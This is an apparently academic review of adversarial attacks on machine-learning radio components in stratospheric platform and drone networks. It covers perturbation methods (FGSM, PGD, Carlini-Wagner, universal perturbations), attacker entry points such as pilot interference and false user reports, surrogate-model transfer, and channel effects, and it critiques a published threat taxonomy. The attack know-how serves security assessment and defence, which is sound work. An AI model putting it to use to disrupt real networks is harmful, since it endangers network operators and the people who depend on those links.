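# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in high-altitude platform and drone networks

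## Aerial networks, their learned components and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, calculated change to its input meant to cause an error. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too faint for a person to notice. Similar attacks can target radio receivers that use trained models to identify signals or estimate how the air path has distorted them. The model's input comes from an antenna, and anyone with a transmitter can add to what that antenna picks up.

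Airborne networks combine radio platforms in the stratosphere with drones that fly much lower. Engineers expect trained models to handle many of the tasks in these networks, from recognising signals to steering beams. Very few of these models have been flown, and nearly everything researchers know about adversarial attacks on them comes from simulated ground networks. How far those findings apply to airborne networks depends on what the aircraft do and what their models take as input, so this section describes the aircraft first.

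### Platforms and links

A high-altitude platform station (HAPS) is an uncrewed aircraft, airship or balloon that carries radio equipment in the stratosphere, typically at about 20 km. It can stay over one region for days or months, whereas a satellite in low orbit passes over in minutes, and it is about 25 times closer to the ground than a satellite at 500 km. Definitions of the altitude range differ. The radio regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) place a HAPS between 20 and 50 km. Ahmad and Alouini (2026), in *HAPS through the Lens of Satellites and UAVs*, use a range of 17 to 27 km to include working programmes that fly just below the ITU minimum.

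The service link connects the platform to its users, and the feeder link connects it to a ground gateway and, through that, to the operator's core network. The aircraft also needs a link for telemetry and commands, which often has its own frequency band (Hjaiji, Ouni and Alouini, 2025, *Cybersecurity of High-Altitude Platform Stations*). A transparent payload amplifies incoming signals and forwards them between the service and feeder links without decoding them. A regenerative payload decodes them on board, so the platform works as a base station. The type of payload largely determines where a learned radio component would run. With a transparent payload, the receiver is on the ground, and the platform amplifies any perturbation along with the signal and sends both down.

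The channel between a HAPS and the ground is comparatively simple. It usually has line of sight, an unobstructed path between transmitter and receiver. The standard model combines one strong direct wave with weaker scattered copies of the signal. A signal takes about 0.07 ms to travel straight down, and Doppler shifts are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than for low-orbit satellites. The industry aims for a service radius of 50 to 100 km, but according to Ahmad and Alouini, no platform holding its position has yet sustained service over such an area.

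In the networks discussed here, uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), or drones, fly well below the stratosphere. Ahmad and Alouini give drones an altitude range of 30 m to 18 km, mostly under 8 km, and flight times of half an hour to 34 hours. A UAV base station is a drone that carries a small cell and serves the phones beneath it. It often flies at about 100 m, since American and European rules limit small drones to roughly 120 m unless the operator has special permission. It needs a backhaul link to a mast on the ground or to a HAPS. A flying ad hoc network (FANET) is a group of drones that relay data for one another without fixed infrastructure. Because the drones move, each has to keep updating its list of neighbours and the routes through them.

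A HAPS above such a group can act as its coordinator. Hjaiji and colleagues list this among the expected roles, with the platform using its on-board computing to manage a swarm of UAVs and take over calculations too heavy for the drones. In the usual design, the drones send up their positions, channel measurements and queue lengths, and the platform sends back transmit powers, frequencies and perhaps waypoints. This is attractive because a HAPS has a wide view and a small drone has little battery to spare for computing, but one wrong output on the platform can reach every drone below.

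### What is flying in late 2026

The fullest public account of a HAPS serving as a phone mast comes from Japan. In August 2026 an airship built by the American company Sceye flew more than 15,000 km from New Mexico to Japan in 13 days and held its position off Cape Muroto within a radius as small as 5 km. SoftBank (2026), the Japanese operator in the trial, reported stable voice calls, text messages and video on smartphones, though the tests were limited in duration, area and number of devices. The airship carried a 4G base station (a regenerative payload, in Ahmad and Alouini's terms) that connected to SoftBank's core network through a ground gateway.

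Two further tests are relevant to drone networks. SoftBank remotely controlled an automated drone through the HAPS, which relayed flight commands to the drone and sent back its position and video. The trial did not attempt to coordinate a network of drones, which is much harder. SoftBank and Sceye also installed a core network and a web server on the airship so that it could answer a phone's request without relaying it to the ground. The average round trip took 68 ms, over 40 percent less than a trip to the cloud. The HAPS Alliance, an industry body, targets 1 to 10 ms end to end, but it assumes more favourable conditions than those of a first trial.

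Sceye (2026) reported that the airship operated at 16.5 to 17 km and made a planned descent after a month in the air, having travelled nearly 30,000 km. This is below the ITU's minimum altitude and below the 18 km that Ahmad and Alouini require before they count a function as proven in flight. The shortfall hardly matters for the radio link, because path loss straight down differs by less than 2 dB between 16.5 and 20 km. A year earlier, SoftBank (2025) had delivered 5G from the air with a newer six-cell payload, also in a field trial.

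Aalto, an Airbus subsidiary, is working towards the same market with Zephyr, a solar-powered fixed-wing aircraft. In March 2025 NTT DOCOMO announced that a Zephyr had been used to make the first radio connection between a fixed-wing HAPS above 18 km and a smartphone on the ground. Ahmad and Alouini note that engineering figures from Aalto's 4G trial, such as sustained throughput and error rates under load, remain unpublished. A Zephyr also stayed aloft for 67 days in 2025, though Aalto lost the aircraft at the end of the flight. Aerospace America reported a target of 200 days. SpaceNews' *Aalto plots Australia base to boost planned high-altitude pseudo satellite service* reports that Aalto's chief executive put Zephyr's current endurance at roughly 90 days, and that Japanese authorities let it fly over water but not close to shore.

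Commercial service in Japan has been delayed. SoftBank now plans to start "from 2027 onward", and Aalto has moved its date from 2026 to 2027. TelecomTV's *SoftBank boasts HAPS trial success, eyes launch in 2027* (2026) adds that the space unit of NTT, SoftBank's rival, is testing with Aalto. In Indonesia, Aalto and the operator Telkomsel hope to hold demonstration flights in 2027 and offer service from 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Sky-high ambitions* (2026).

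Other solar aircraft fly observation missions. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi firm breaks own record for longest autonomous flight* (2026), Mira Aerospace has beaten its own record for the longest autonomous flight in European airspace, with an aircraft that served in a three-month wildfire campaign. *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a 29-hour flight over Fuerteventura by UAVOS's solar-powered ApusNeo. The aircraft reached 14,500 m, which is high for a drone but below the usual altitude of a HAPS.

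Ahmad and Alouini took nineteen functions that satellites already perform and checked which ones a HAPS had also performed at 18 km or above while returning useful data. They found five, including broadband relay, and the evidence for them comes from only four flight programmes. Most of that evidence was reported by the operators themselves, and at most one function has peer-reviewed support.

Lower-altitude deployments have a longer history. AT&T flew a tethered drone with an LTE cell over Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and mesh radios for drones are ordinary commercial products. None of this requires a trained model in the radio chain, and SoftBank and Sceye mentioned none in their accounts of the Japanese trial. SoftBank said it will explore AI-RAN, the merging of AI with the radio access network, in future.

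### Four learned components

Researchers have published many trained models for radio, but most of the published attacks that could matter to an aerial network target four kinds of model.

A modulation recogniser identifies the scheme a transmitter used to encode bits on a radio wave. It takes a short block of received samples, commonly 128 complex numbers, and outputs a score for each scheme on a list. A receiver uses the top-scoring scheme to choose a demodulator, and a monitoring station may use it to flag an unfamiliar transmitter or a drone.

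Channel estimation uses pilots, known signals that a transmitter sends so that the receiver can measure how the radio path changes them. The model takes the received pilots and estimates how the path changes a signal for all the frequencies and antennas in use. This estimate is called channel state information (CSI). The receiver uses it to undo the distortion, and the transmitter uses it to choose power and beams, so an error in the estimate affects these later steps. The usual measure of error is the normalised mean-square error (NMSE), the energy of the estimation error divided by that of the true channel, which equals 0 dB when the two energies are the same.

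A resource allocation model takes the network's state as input, including channel gains, queue lengths and sometimes the positions of users and drones. It outputs transmit powers or an assignment of users to frequencies and platforms, which the scheduler and power amplifiers carry out. Many designs use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to increase a reward such as total data rate. In these designs, a wrong decision can also change the model's next input.

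Beam selection determines the direction in which an antenna array points its energy. The array has a codebook of perhaps dozens of narrow beams, and trying all of them takes time, so a model predicts which beam is best from the received power on a few trial beams or, in some designs, from a position or a camera image. The array's phase shifters then form the chosen beam. A moving platform has to repeat the selection often.

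All four have been simulated many times. Modulation recognition is the closest to being a product, as the American company DeepSig sells a neural-network signal classifier for it. Ahmad and Alouini judge that current low-power processors would let a solar aircraft run inference on board within its weight and power limits, at least for surveillance sensors. Few papers cover HAPS in particular. Svistunov, Akhtarshenas and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Earth and Space*, name AI-driven resource allocation as a key technology for these platforms, but found that earlier surveys of AI in airborne and satellite networks had concentrated on satellites and UAVs. Security research has a similar gap. Hjaiji and colleagues list adversarial attacks on AI systems among the threats to HAPS, but their own experiment simulates denial of service by flooding the network with traffic.

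One learned controller was used regularly in the stratosphere, but it steered balloons and did not handle radio signals. Loon, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, provided internet access from unpowered helium balloons, which could steer only by rising or sinking into a wind blowing the right way. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido, Castro and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network in simulation to choose whether to rise, sink or stay at the same altitude. Its inputs were wind measurements and forecasts, with their uncertainty, and the state of the balloon. In a 39-day controlled test over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of their station 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Loon's earlier hand-designed controller. Alphabet closed the project in 2021, and SoftBank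 bought some of its patents.

Loon showed that a trained model can run a stratospheric platform for weeks. The test included no attacker, so it gives no evidence of how such a model behaves under attack. An attacker would have had to falsify wind data or forecasts, which is a different task from transmitting a waveform.

### Adversarial perturbations as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the model's input, $f$ for the model and $y$ for the correct output. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to the input, calculated to make the output wrong. The attacker wants the error to be large while $\delta$ stays small, which gives a constrained optimisation:

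$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the component's output gets worse. The same scheme covers all four components because $L$ can be chosen to suit each one. For modulation recognition and beam selection, it is usually the designer's training loss. For a channel estimator, the attacker can use the squared error of the estimate, and for a power allocator, the drop in the network's total data rate.

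The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ fixes the meaning of "small". Work on images often uses $p=\infty$, which caps the change to each pixel separately. In radio $p=2$ is more natural, because the squared 2-norm of a block of samples is its energy. The limit then translates directly into the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power or energy of the perturbation divided by that of the legitimate signal, in decibels:

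$$\varepsilon=\|x\|_2\cdot 10^{\,\mathrm{PSR}/20}.$$

Here the PSR applies at the receiver, because $x$ and $\delta$ are both defined at the model's input. At a PSR of −20 dB, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's energy and a tenth of its amplitude.

The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Close to $x$, the loss changes by about $\delta^{\top}g$, where $g=\nabla_x L(f(x),y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each component of $\delta$ may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every one of them by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss:

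$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

With a limit on energy, the same argument gives $\delta=\varepsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$, which suits radio. To target a particular wrong answer, an attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and reverses the sign of $\delta$. Either attack requires computing only one gradient.

A single step works badly when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region after each:

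$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any point outside the limit around the original $x$ to the nearest point within it. Under an energy limit, the projection scales the accumulated perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$, and the normalised gradient replaces the sign. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the procedure increases the loss. Attackers commonly start from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the model. A model that withstands FGSM may still fail under PGD, so a robustness figure obtained with FGSM alone is weak evidence.

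Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. They let the size of the perturbation vary and looked for the smallest one that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$. The second term falls as the score for class $t$ rises relative to the highest other score, and stops falling once class $t$ leads by the margin $\kappa$. The attacker searches for a value of $c$ just large enough for the attack to succeed. The original method also includes a change of variables that keeps pixel values in their legal range, which is unnecessary for radio samples. The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow, but it estimates how much perturbation energy can be added to a given input before the model fails, which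 engineers often want to know.

All three methods calculate a fresh perturbation for each input. On the air that is a severe demand. At a million samples per second a block of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds, and the attacker would have to know the block before it reached the receiver. A universal perturbation avoids this, since it is one perturbation that works on many different inputs without being recalculated. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, defined it as a vector $v$ with

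$$\|v\|_p\le\xi\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat k(x+v)\ne \hat k(x)\big]\ge 1-\zeta ,$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the class the model assigns to $x$, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\xi$ the size limit and $\zeta$ the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. To find $v$, they went through a set of sample inputs. Whenever the current $v$ failed to change the class of a sample, they added the smallest extra push that did, scaled the result back to the permitted size and went on, repeating the round until $v$ worked on enough of the set.

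Each formula uses the model's gradients, so the formulas assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and must obtain a substitute for those gradients elsewhere.

### A linear example with 256 inputs

A linear classifier shows why such a weak signal can do damage even though receivers cope with far stronger noise. Suppose the classifier takes 128 complex samples, or 256 real numbers, and computes the score $s=w^{\top}x$. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. Every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input value has an average power of 1. Suppose also that a block from class A has a score of 20.

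Random noise at a PSR of −20 dB moves each value by about 0.1. Some of these changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the typical net shift is $0.1\times\sqrt{256}=1.6$. Bringing the score below zero would take a shift 12.5 times that size, which in practice never happens.

An attacker with the same energy moves each value by exactly 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score. These changes add up to a shift of $0.1\times256=25.6$, so the score drops to −5.6 and the classifier reports class B. The aligned perturbation shifts the score 16 times as far as noise of equal power typically does, an advantage of $20\log_{10}16\approx24$ dB.

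The same 24 dB gap appears when the shift is fixed and the power varies. To lower the score by 20, the attacker must change each value by 0.078, a PSR of about −22 dB. Noise needs 1.25 per value to produce a typical shift of 20, a PSR of about +2 dB, which is stronger than the signal. A link budget that treats the attacker as one more source of noise therefore overestimates the power the attacker needs by about 24 dB.

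The factor of 16 also holds for unequal weights. For any weights $w$ and $n$ inputs, an aligned perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and random noise of the same energy typically shifts it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt n$, so the ratio is always $\sqrt n$. The advantage therefore grows with the length of the input and reaches 33 dB with 1,024 complex samples. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic and ensure that the sign version of FGSM and the energy-limited version give the same perturbation.

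The aligned perturbation in the example also depends only on $w$, so the same $\delta$ lowers the score of every block by 25.6. It is therefore a universal perturbation, but it is one-sided because it pushes blocks of class B further into class B. Neural networks are not linear, and their gradient changes from input to input, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for small changes to accumulate in the same way. For a real network, 24 dB is therefore a guide to the size of the effect, and the true figure has to be measured.

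The calculation also assumes that the perturbation arrives exactly as the attacker designed it. If the radio path rotates its phase by an angle $\theta$ relative to the signal, the shift is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the shift, and a rotation of 90 degrees eliminates it.

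## Where an attacker can act and what the attacker must know

In the linear example, the attacker knew the classifier's weights and the perturbation arrived exactly as calculated. A real attacker has to work for both, and the difficulty depends on which input the attacker can reach. An assessment of an aerial network should therefore start by listing every input to each learned component, tracing each one to its origin and noting who could change it along the way.

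Antennas are only part of that list. A modulation recogniser uses only radio samples as input, but a power allocator on a HAPS relies largely on reports from phones and drones, and every model depends on its training data.

### Six entry points

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Components reached | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal added over the air | A transmitter on the right frequency that the receiver's antenna can pick up | Modulation recogniser; beam selector that uses received power | Altered samples lead to a wrong modulation label or a wrong beam |
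| Interference with pilots | The same, plus the timing and pattern of the pilots | Channel estimator, and through it power and beam control | Wrong CSI |
| False reports from a dishonest user | A valid subscription and a modified phone or modem | Resource allocator; beam selector; any model that uses reported CSI | The network plans for channels, queues or positions that do not exist |
| Captured drone | Physical or remote control of one member of the network | The coordinator's allocator; neighbours' routing; the models on the drone itself | False reports with valid credentials, and possibly a copy of the model |
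| Poisoned training data | A way to contribute data, or to transmit while the operator records it | Any component, from its next training run | The model learns a lasting error, or one that a chosen signal triggers |
| Compromised network controller | Administrator access on the platform, at the gateway or in the core network | Every component the controller feeds | The attacker edits inputs or outputs directly |

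Adding a signal over the air requires the least access, because the attacker joins no network and breaks no encryption. The signal must enter the platform's own antenna if the payload is regenerative. If the payload is transparent, the attacker can also aim at the ground gateway.

Pilot symbols are in one respect easier to attack than data, because mobile standards publish how transmitters generate them and so leave the attacker less to guess. Timing the attack is harder than predicting the symbols. Hjaiji and colleagues list jammers that target pilot or synchronisation symbols among the threats to HAPS.

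A dishonest user can attack without designing a waveform. Phones measure the quality of the base station's signal and report it, and a user can modify a phone to report a false value. Encrypting the report would not prevent this, because the phone would encrypt the false value. The PSR does not apply to this attack, because the limit is how far the report can depart from the truth and remain plausible, rather than transmit power. An assessor has to set a different limit, such as the range of channel gains that a phone at that position could measure.

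A captured drone can send false reports, and it may also carry a trained model. If the whole fleet runs the same weights, capturing one drone gives the attacker full knowledge of the model on all the others.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the training data is collected. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* that a wireless attacker cannot edit a training set directly, as someone who uploads images to a public collection can. The attacker has to influence what the victim records, for example by transmitting while the victim senses the channel. If a network retrains on data from its own flights, the attacker has repeated chances to do this.

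An attacker who controls the network controller hardly needs an adversarial perturbation, since they can set the transmit powers directly. This matters when interpreting simulations, many of which add the perturbation to stored samples just before the model. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) calls this "direct access" and notes that it assumes the attacker has already compromised the receiver's signal processing. The paper treats it as a way to measure a classifier's worst-case performance.

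The same threat model has two more positions for the attacker. In "self protect", the transmitter perturbs its own signal to fool an eavesdropper, as a drone operator might do to hide from a monitoring station. The perturbation stays synchronised with the signal, but it also reaches the intended receiver and can cause bit errors there. In "cover", a separate device sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the victim's antenna. An outsider attacking a HAPS link is in this position, the hardest of the three. Flowers and colleagues simulated the other two and left this one to future work.

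*Obtaining physical layer data of latest generation networks for investigating adversary attacks* (Ushakova, Ushakov and Legashev, 2024) gives a similar inventory of six learned functions in mobile networks on the ground. It lists a broadcast radio signal as a route into all six. It adds falsified user feedback for channel estimation, a spoofed position for power control, and false data and fake requests for scheduling. The inventory applies fairly well to aerial networks, because a HAPS base station needs the same functions. In simulation, a 10 percent change in signal-to-noise ratio during an attack on channel coding cut the data rate by 9.3 percent, and a 40 percent change cut it by 35.9 percent. These results are less useful here, because they show the effect of a worse channel and the paper doesn't explain how an attacker would calculate the signal that causes it.

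### Four kinds of knowledge

On a link narrow enough for each radio path to act as a single complex factor, the model's input is

$$x_{\text{received}} = h\,s + g\,p + n .$$

Here $s$ is the legitimate signal, $h$ is its channel to the receiver, $p$ is the attacker's waveform, $g$ is the attacker's channel to the receiver, and $n$ is noise. The perturbation $\delta$ in the earlier formulas is the product $g\,p$. To calculate a perfect $p$, the attacker must know the model, the signal $h\,s$ arriving at that moment, and $g$. Knowledge of the training data matters mainly when the attacker lacks the model.

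The usual labels for attacker knowledge do not separate these four items. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten) places grey-box attacks, made with partial knowledge, between white-box and black-box attacks. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) includes the training data in its definition of white-box knowledge. None of these labels specifies whether the attacker knows $h\,s$ or $g$, which may be harder for a radio attacker to get than the weights. A published result is easier to judge if its authors state all four items separately.

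An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, to do the same task. The attacker records signals like those the victim receives, labels them and trains the surrogate on them, then calculates a perturbation that fools the surrogate and transmits it. The attack works if the perturbation also fools the victim's model, which is called transfer. Transfer is plausible because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to respond to similar features.

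In the linear approximation, even a crude surrogate can be much more effective than random noise. If its gradient lies at an angle $\varphi$ to the victim's, a perturbation of fixed energy along it achieves $\cos\varphi$ of the best possible shift. With 256 inputs, random noise typically achieves 1/16 of that shift, which is 24 dB below what an attacker with full knowledge achieves. A surrogate with $\cos\varphi=0.5$ is only 6 dB below full knowledge, and therefore 18 dB better than noise.

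Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, tested transfer on a convolutional network that recognises eleven classes of modulation. They calculated a universal perturbation against a fully connected surrogate network, then shifted it in time at random. In simulation, it did about as much damage as a universal perturbation calculated on the convolutional network itself. The attacker did not need to know the current signal, because the perturbation was universal, or synchronise with it, because the perturbation tolerated shifts. The shifts were circular, so samples pushed off the end of the block reappeared at the start. An attacker who repeats a 128-sample waveform continuously would produce the same effect at a receiver that cuts the signal into 128-sample blocks.

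Sadeghi and Larsson call this a black-box attack, but Flowers and colleagues observe that the attacker had the victim's full training set and that the perturbation passed through no radio channel. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can succeed without the weights, the current signal or exact timing. It does not show whether the attack still works when the attacker also lacks the data and does not know $g$.

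Those two gaps tend to occur together in practice. Adesina and colleagues explain in their review that an attacker collects training data over a different channel from the victim's, so the surrogate learns from different signals. If the victim is a receiver at 20 km, an attacker on the ground would record signals shaped by ground-level reflections that may barely reach the platform. They also report that attacks on models that take time-domain samples do not necessarily transfer to models that take frequency features. An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of input may therefore gain little from a surrogate.

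Querying a model is another common substitute for having a copy of it. An attacker can submit thousands of inputs to an online image classifier and read the answers. A radio receiver offers no such interface, but its behaviour may still reveal its decisions. *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (2018) describes a simulated jammer that had no information about the algorithm a transmitter used to find free moments on the channel. The jammer monitored the channel and any available acknowledgements from the receiver, learned to predict which transmissions would succeed, and jammed those. A subscriber on a HAPS network could similarly watch which beam, frequency or data rate the network assigns. A monitoring station that never transmits gives an outsider much less to learn from.

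An attacker has no easy substitute for knowing $g$. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (November 2026) presents its white-box results as a benchmark, because real attackers may lack perfect synchronisation and channel knowledge and would then do less damage. Even knowing the channel may not be enough, since filtering and quantisation in the receiver can change the perturbation before it reaches the model, as *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* warns.

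These access problems make some published threat rankings hard to use. Sanon and colleagues sort attack methods for 6G into realistic, unrealistic, solvable and impractical. They rate FGSM as realistic because it is fast and takes little computation, although they class it as a white-box attack and call white-box attacks the least practical kind. For a radio attacker, obtaining the model and getting the perturbation into the receiver intact are usually larger obstacles than computing one gradient. They also say that a shortage of real-world data and deployed models makes the impact difficult to judge.

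### Perturbation, jamming, replay and spoofing

Reports on HAPS security sometimes conflate adversarial perturbations with other attacks that use a transmitter, such as jamming. Jamming adds interference so that the receiver can no longer recover the signal. It works on any receiver, with or without a trained model, and engineers measure its effect in bit errors or lost connections. An adversarial perturbation is meant to change the model's output and may leave the message readable. In one of the self-protect simulations by Flowers and colleagues, a white-box perturbation at a PSR of −4 dB, measured at the transmitter, reduced a classifier's accuracy on a simple two-phase signal to about zero with no noticeable rise in bit errors. This held only at signal-to-noise ratios above 15 dB.

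In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine transmission and sends it again. In a spoofing attack, the attacker imitates a legitimate sender, often with a newly made signal. The attacker can send either signal while the legitimate transmitter is silent, whereas a perturbation attack needs an existing signal to alter.

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, compared replay and spoofing in simulation. A receiver used a neural network to decide whether a signal came from one particular transmitter, based on the combined effects of its waveform, hardware and radio path. Random signals passed as genuine 7.86 percent of the time and replayed signals 36.2 percent. The attackers also used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. A generator at the attacker's transmitter produced signals, and a discriminator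 at the attacker's receiver, placed close to the victim, tried to distinguish them from real ones and sent back a one-bit result. After training, 76.2 percent of the generated signals passed.

The attack's success depended on the position of the attacker's transmitter. The legitimate transmitter and receiver were 10 units apart, and moving the attacker's transmitter one unit after training lowered the success rate to 65.2 percent. Shi and colleagues also modelled every path as Rayleigh fading, in which scattered waves arrive with no dominant direct wave. A HAPS link usually has line of sight, so the percentages do not apply to it, although the method might.

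Some attacks fit more than one category. The jammer that learned from acknowledgements used a neural network to choose when to transmit, but it still sent interference. *Adversarial Jamming for a More Effective Constellation Attack* (2022) goes further by modelling the demodulator as a neural network and building the jamming waveform itself as an adversarial example. The waveform is constructed as a perturbation, but its purpose is jamming because it aims to cause symbol errors. Purpose matters more for an assessment because it determines what to measure.

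### Noise of equal power as the baseline

Any added signal will make a model fail if it is strong enough. A drop in accuracy under attack therefore doesn't, alone, show whether the calculated shape of the perturbation caused the damage or whether ordinary interference would have done the same. Every test needs a second run in which noise of equal power replaces the perturbation.

Sadeghi and Larsson compared their universal perturbation with Gaussian noise of the same power. At a PSR of −10 dB at the model's input, the perturbation halved the recogniser's accuracy, while the noise did much less harm. Flowers and colleagues compared how much power each kind of interference needed to do the same damage. In their direct-access test, FGSM at −10 dB pushed an eleven-class recogniser's accuracy below random guessing, and Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the same.

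The 8 dB advantage is about a factor of six in power, far below the 24 dB that the linear example gives for the same number of inputs. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the single-step FGSM, which puts equal energy into every sample, including samples that barely affect the model's output. A stronger attack could increase the advantage.

The noise used for comparison should match the perturbation in power, bandwidth and timing, and both should pass through the same channel and receiver filters. Otherwise a filter may remove most of the noise and leave the perturbation, which would exaggerate the attacker's skill. False reports have no power to match, so the control for them should be random errors of the same size in the same fields.

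### The HAPS threat taxonomy and its evidence

The most detailed published list of threats to HAPS is the November 2025 taxonomy by Hjaiji and colleagues. Its seven classes are jamming, replay, system intrusion, data manipulation and identity deception, adversarial attacks on machine learning, denial of service, and supply-chain attacks. It lists the subsystems at risk and the main impact for each class. For adversarial attacks, the subsystems are modulation recognition, channel estimation, resource allocation (including power) and perception, and the impacts are misclassification, poor use of resources and degraded autonomy.

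This is a useful checklist, particularly because it ties each threat to a part of the aircraft. It provides much less evidence of how well adversarial attacks would work. The paper's only experiment is the denial-of-service simulation, which involves no learned model. In it, the ground station's commands stop getting through once traffic exceeds the platform's processing capacity. The authors say the simulation also validates their proposed safeguards, but the results they report are packet counts against a capacity threshold. They state in their limitations section that they ran no on-air or hardware-in-the-loop tests.

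The adversarial section therefore relies on other people's work, and several of its citations do not match what the original papers report. It correctly cites Sadeghi and Larsson for attacks on modulation recognition, but it also cites them for attacks on channel estimation, which they did not test. They conjecture at the end of their paper that other learned components of the radio layer may have the same weakness. For power allocation, the taxonomy relies on a study by Sahay and colleagues of massive MIMO networks, whose base stations have large antenna arrays. That study did attack a power allocator, so applying its results to HAPS means extrapolating to a different network but not to a different task.

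The review of related work correctly describes the paper by Shi and colleagues as a study of signal spoofing. The adversarial section presents it as an attack on modulation classifiers, but the classifier only decided whether a signal came from the expected transmitter, which used the same modulation throughout. Later, the taxonomy cites it for promising results in detecting network intrusions on UAVs, although Shi and colleagues simulated neither network intrusions nor UAVs.

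Another error matters more for aerial networks. According to the taxonomy, over-the-air experiments by Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues showed that attacks survive realistic channels, "including atmospheric effects typical in HAPS communications". *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, the preprint by Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), reports no such experiment. They applied FGSM to stored samples from a synthetic dataset, which lowered a four-class recogniser's accuracy from 99.9 to 48.2 percent, and mainly studied how to detect the altered samples. They wrote that it was unclear whether such attacks still work over the air, and they did not examine how the channel affects one of their two detection tests.

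*Adversarial examples in RF deep learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Vanhoy, 2019), the conference version the taxonomy cites, has the same focus. Its abstract describes two detection tests and an analysis of how well they work for different propagation channels and waveforms, but does not mention the atmosphere or high-altitude platforms. An assessor should therefore not count this work as evidence that a perturbation survives the path to or from the stratosphere.

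Svistunov and colleagues give the same list of threats in their HAPS survey, but they are summarising another review and add no test of an adversarial attack, so this is not independent support.

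## Whether a perturbation can reach an aerial receiver

No one seems to have published a test of an adversarial perturbation on a link to or from the stratosphere, so assessments of such links have to rely on ground simulations and calculation. The perturbation must arrive strong enough, in the right phase and at the right time. An aerial link makes some of these conditions easier for the attacker to meet and others harder.

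In the earlier equation for the received signal, a single complex factor $g$ stood for everything between the attacker's transmitter and the receiver. Splitting that factor into its parts gives

$$r[k]=h\,s[k]+a\,e^{j(\theta+2\pi\nu k)}\,p[k-\tau]+n[k],\qquad a^2=\frac{G_{\mathrm t}G_{\mathrm r}}{L}\,|f|^2 .$$

Here $k$ is the sample index, and $s$, $h$, $p$ and $n$ are defined as before. The amplitude factor $a$ combines the path loss $L$, the fading $f$, and the gains $G_{\mathrm t}$ and $G_{\mathrm r}$ of the attacker's and receiver's antennas toward each other. The perturbation arrives rotated by a phase $\theta$ relative to the signal, with a frequency offset $\nu$ (as a fraction of the sample rate) and a delay of $\tau$ samples.

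### Errors in power, phase, frequency and time

An attacker can make up for a small $a$ with a stronger transmitter, up to the limits of the hardware. *AIR* (2023), which covers attacks on a learned receiver, caps both the power of the perturbation and its peak-to-average ratio, because a power amplifier distorts a waveform whose peaks are too high.

Extra power helps less when the phase is wrong. In the linear example, a phase error of $\theta$ multiplied the shift in the score by $\cos\theta$. If the phase is uniformly random and the attacker has 6 dB more power than a perfectly aligned attack would need, the attack works for errors of up to 60 degrees either way, which is a third of all cases. Even unlimited power cannot raise that share above half, because in the other half the perturbation pushes the score in the wrong direction.

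A frequency offset makes the phase turn steadily during the block. Flowers and colleagues trained a classifier on offsets of up to 1 percent of the sample rate, then varied the offset of adversarial signals. An offset of 0.1 percent, which turns the phase by 46 degrees over 128 samples, raised accuracy under attack by about 10 percent.

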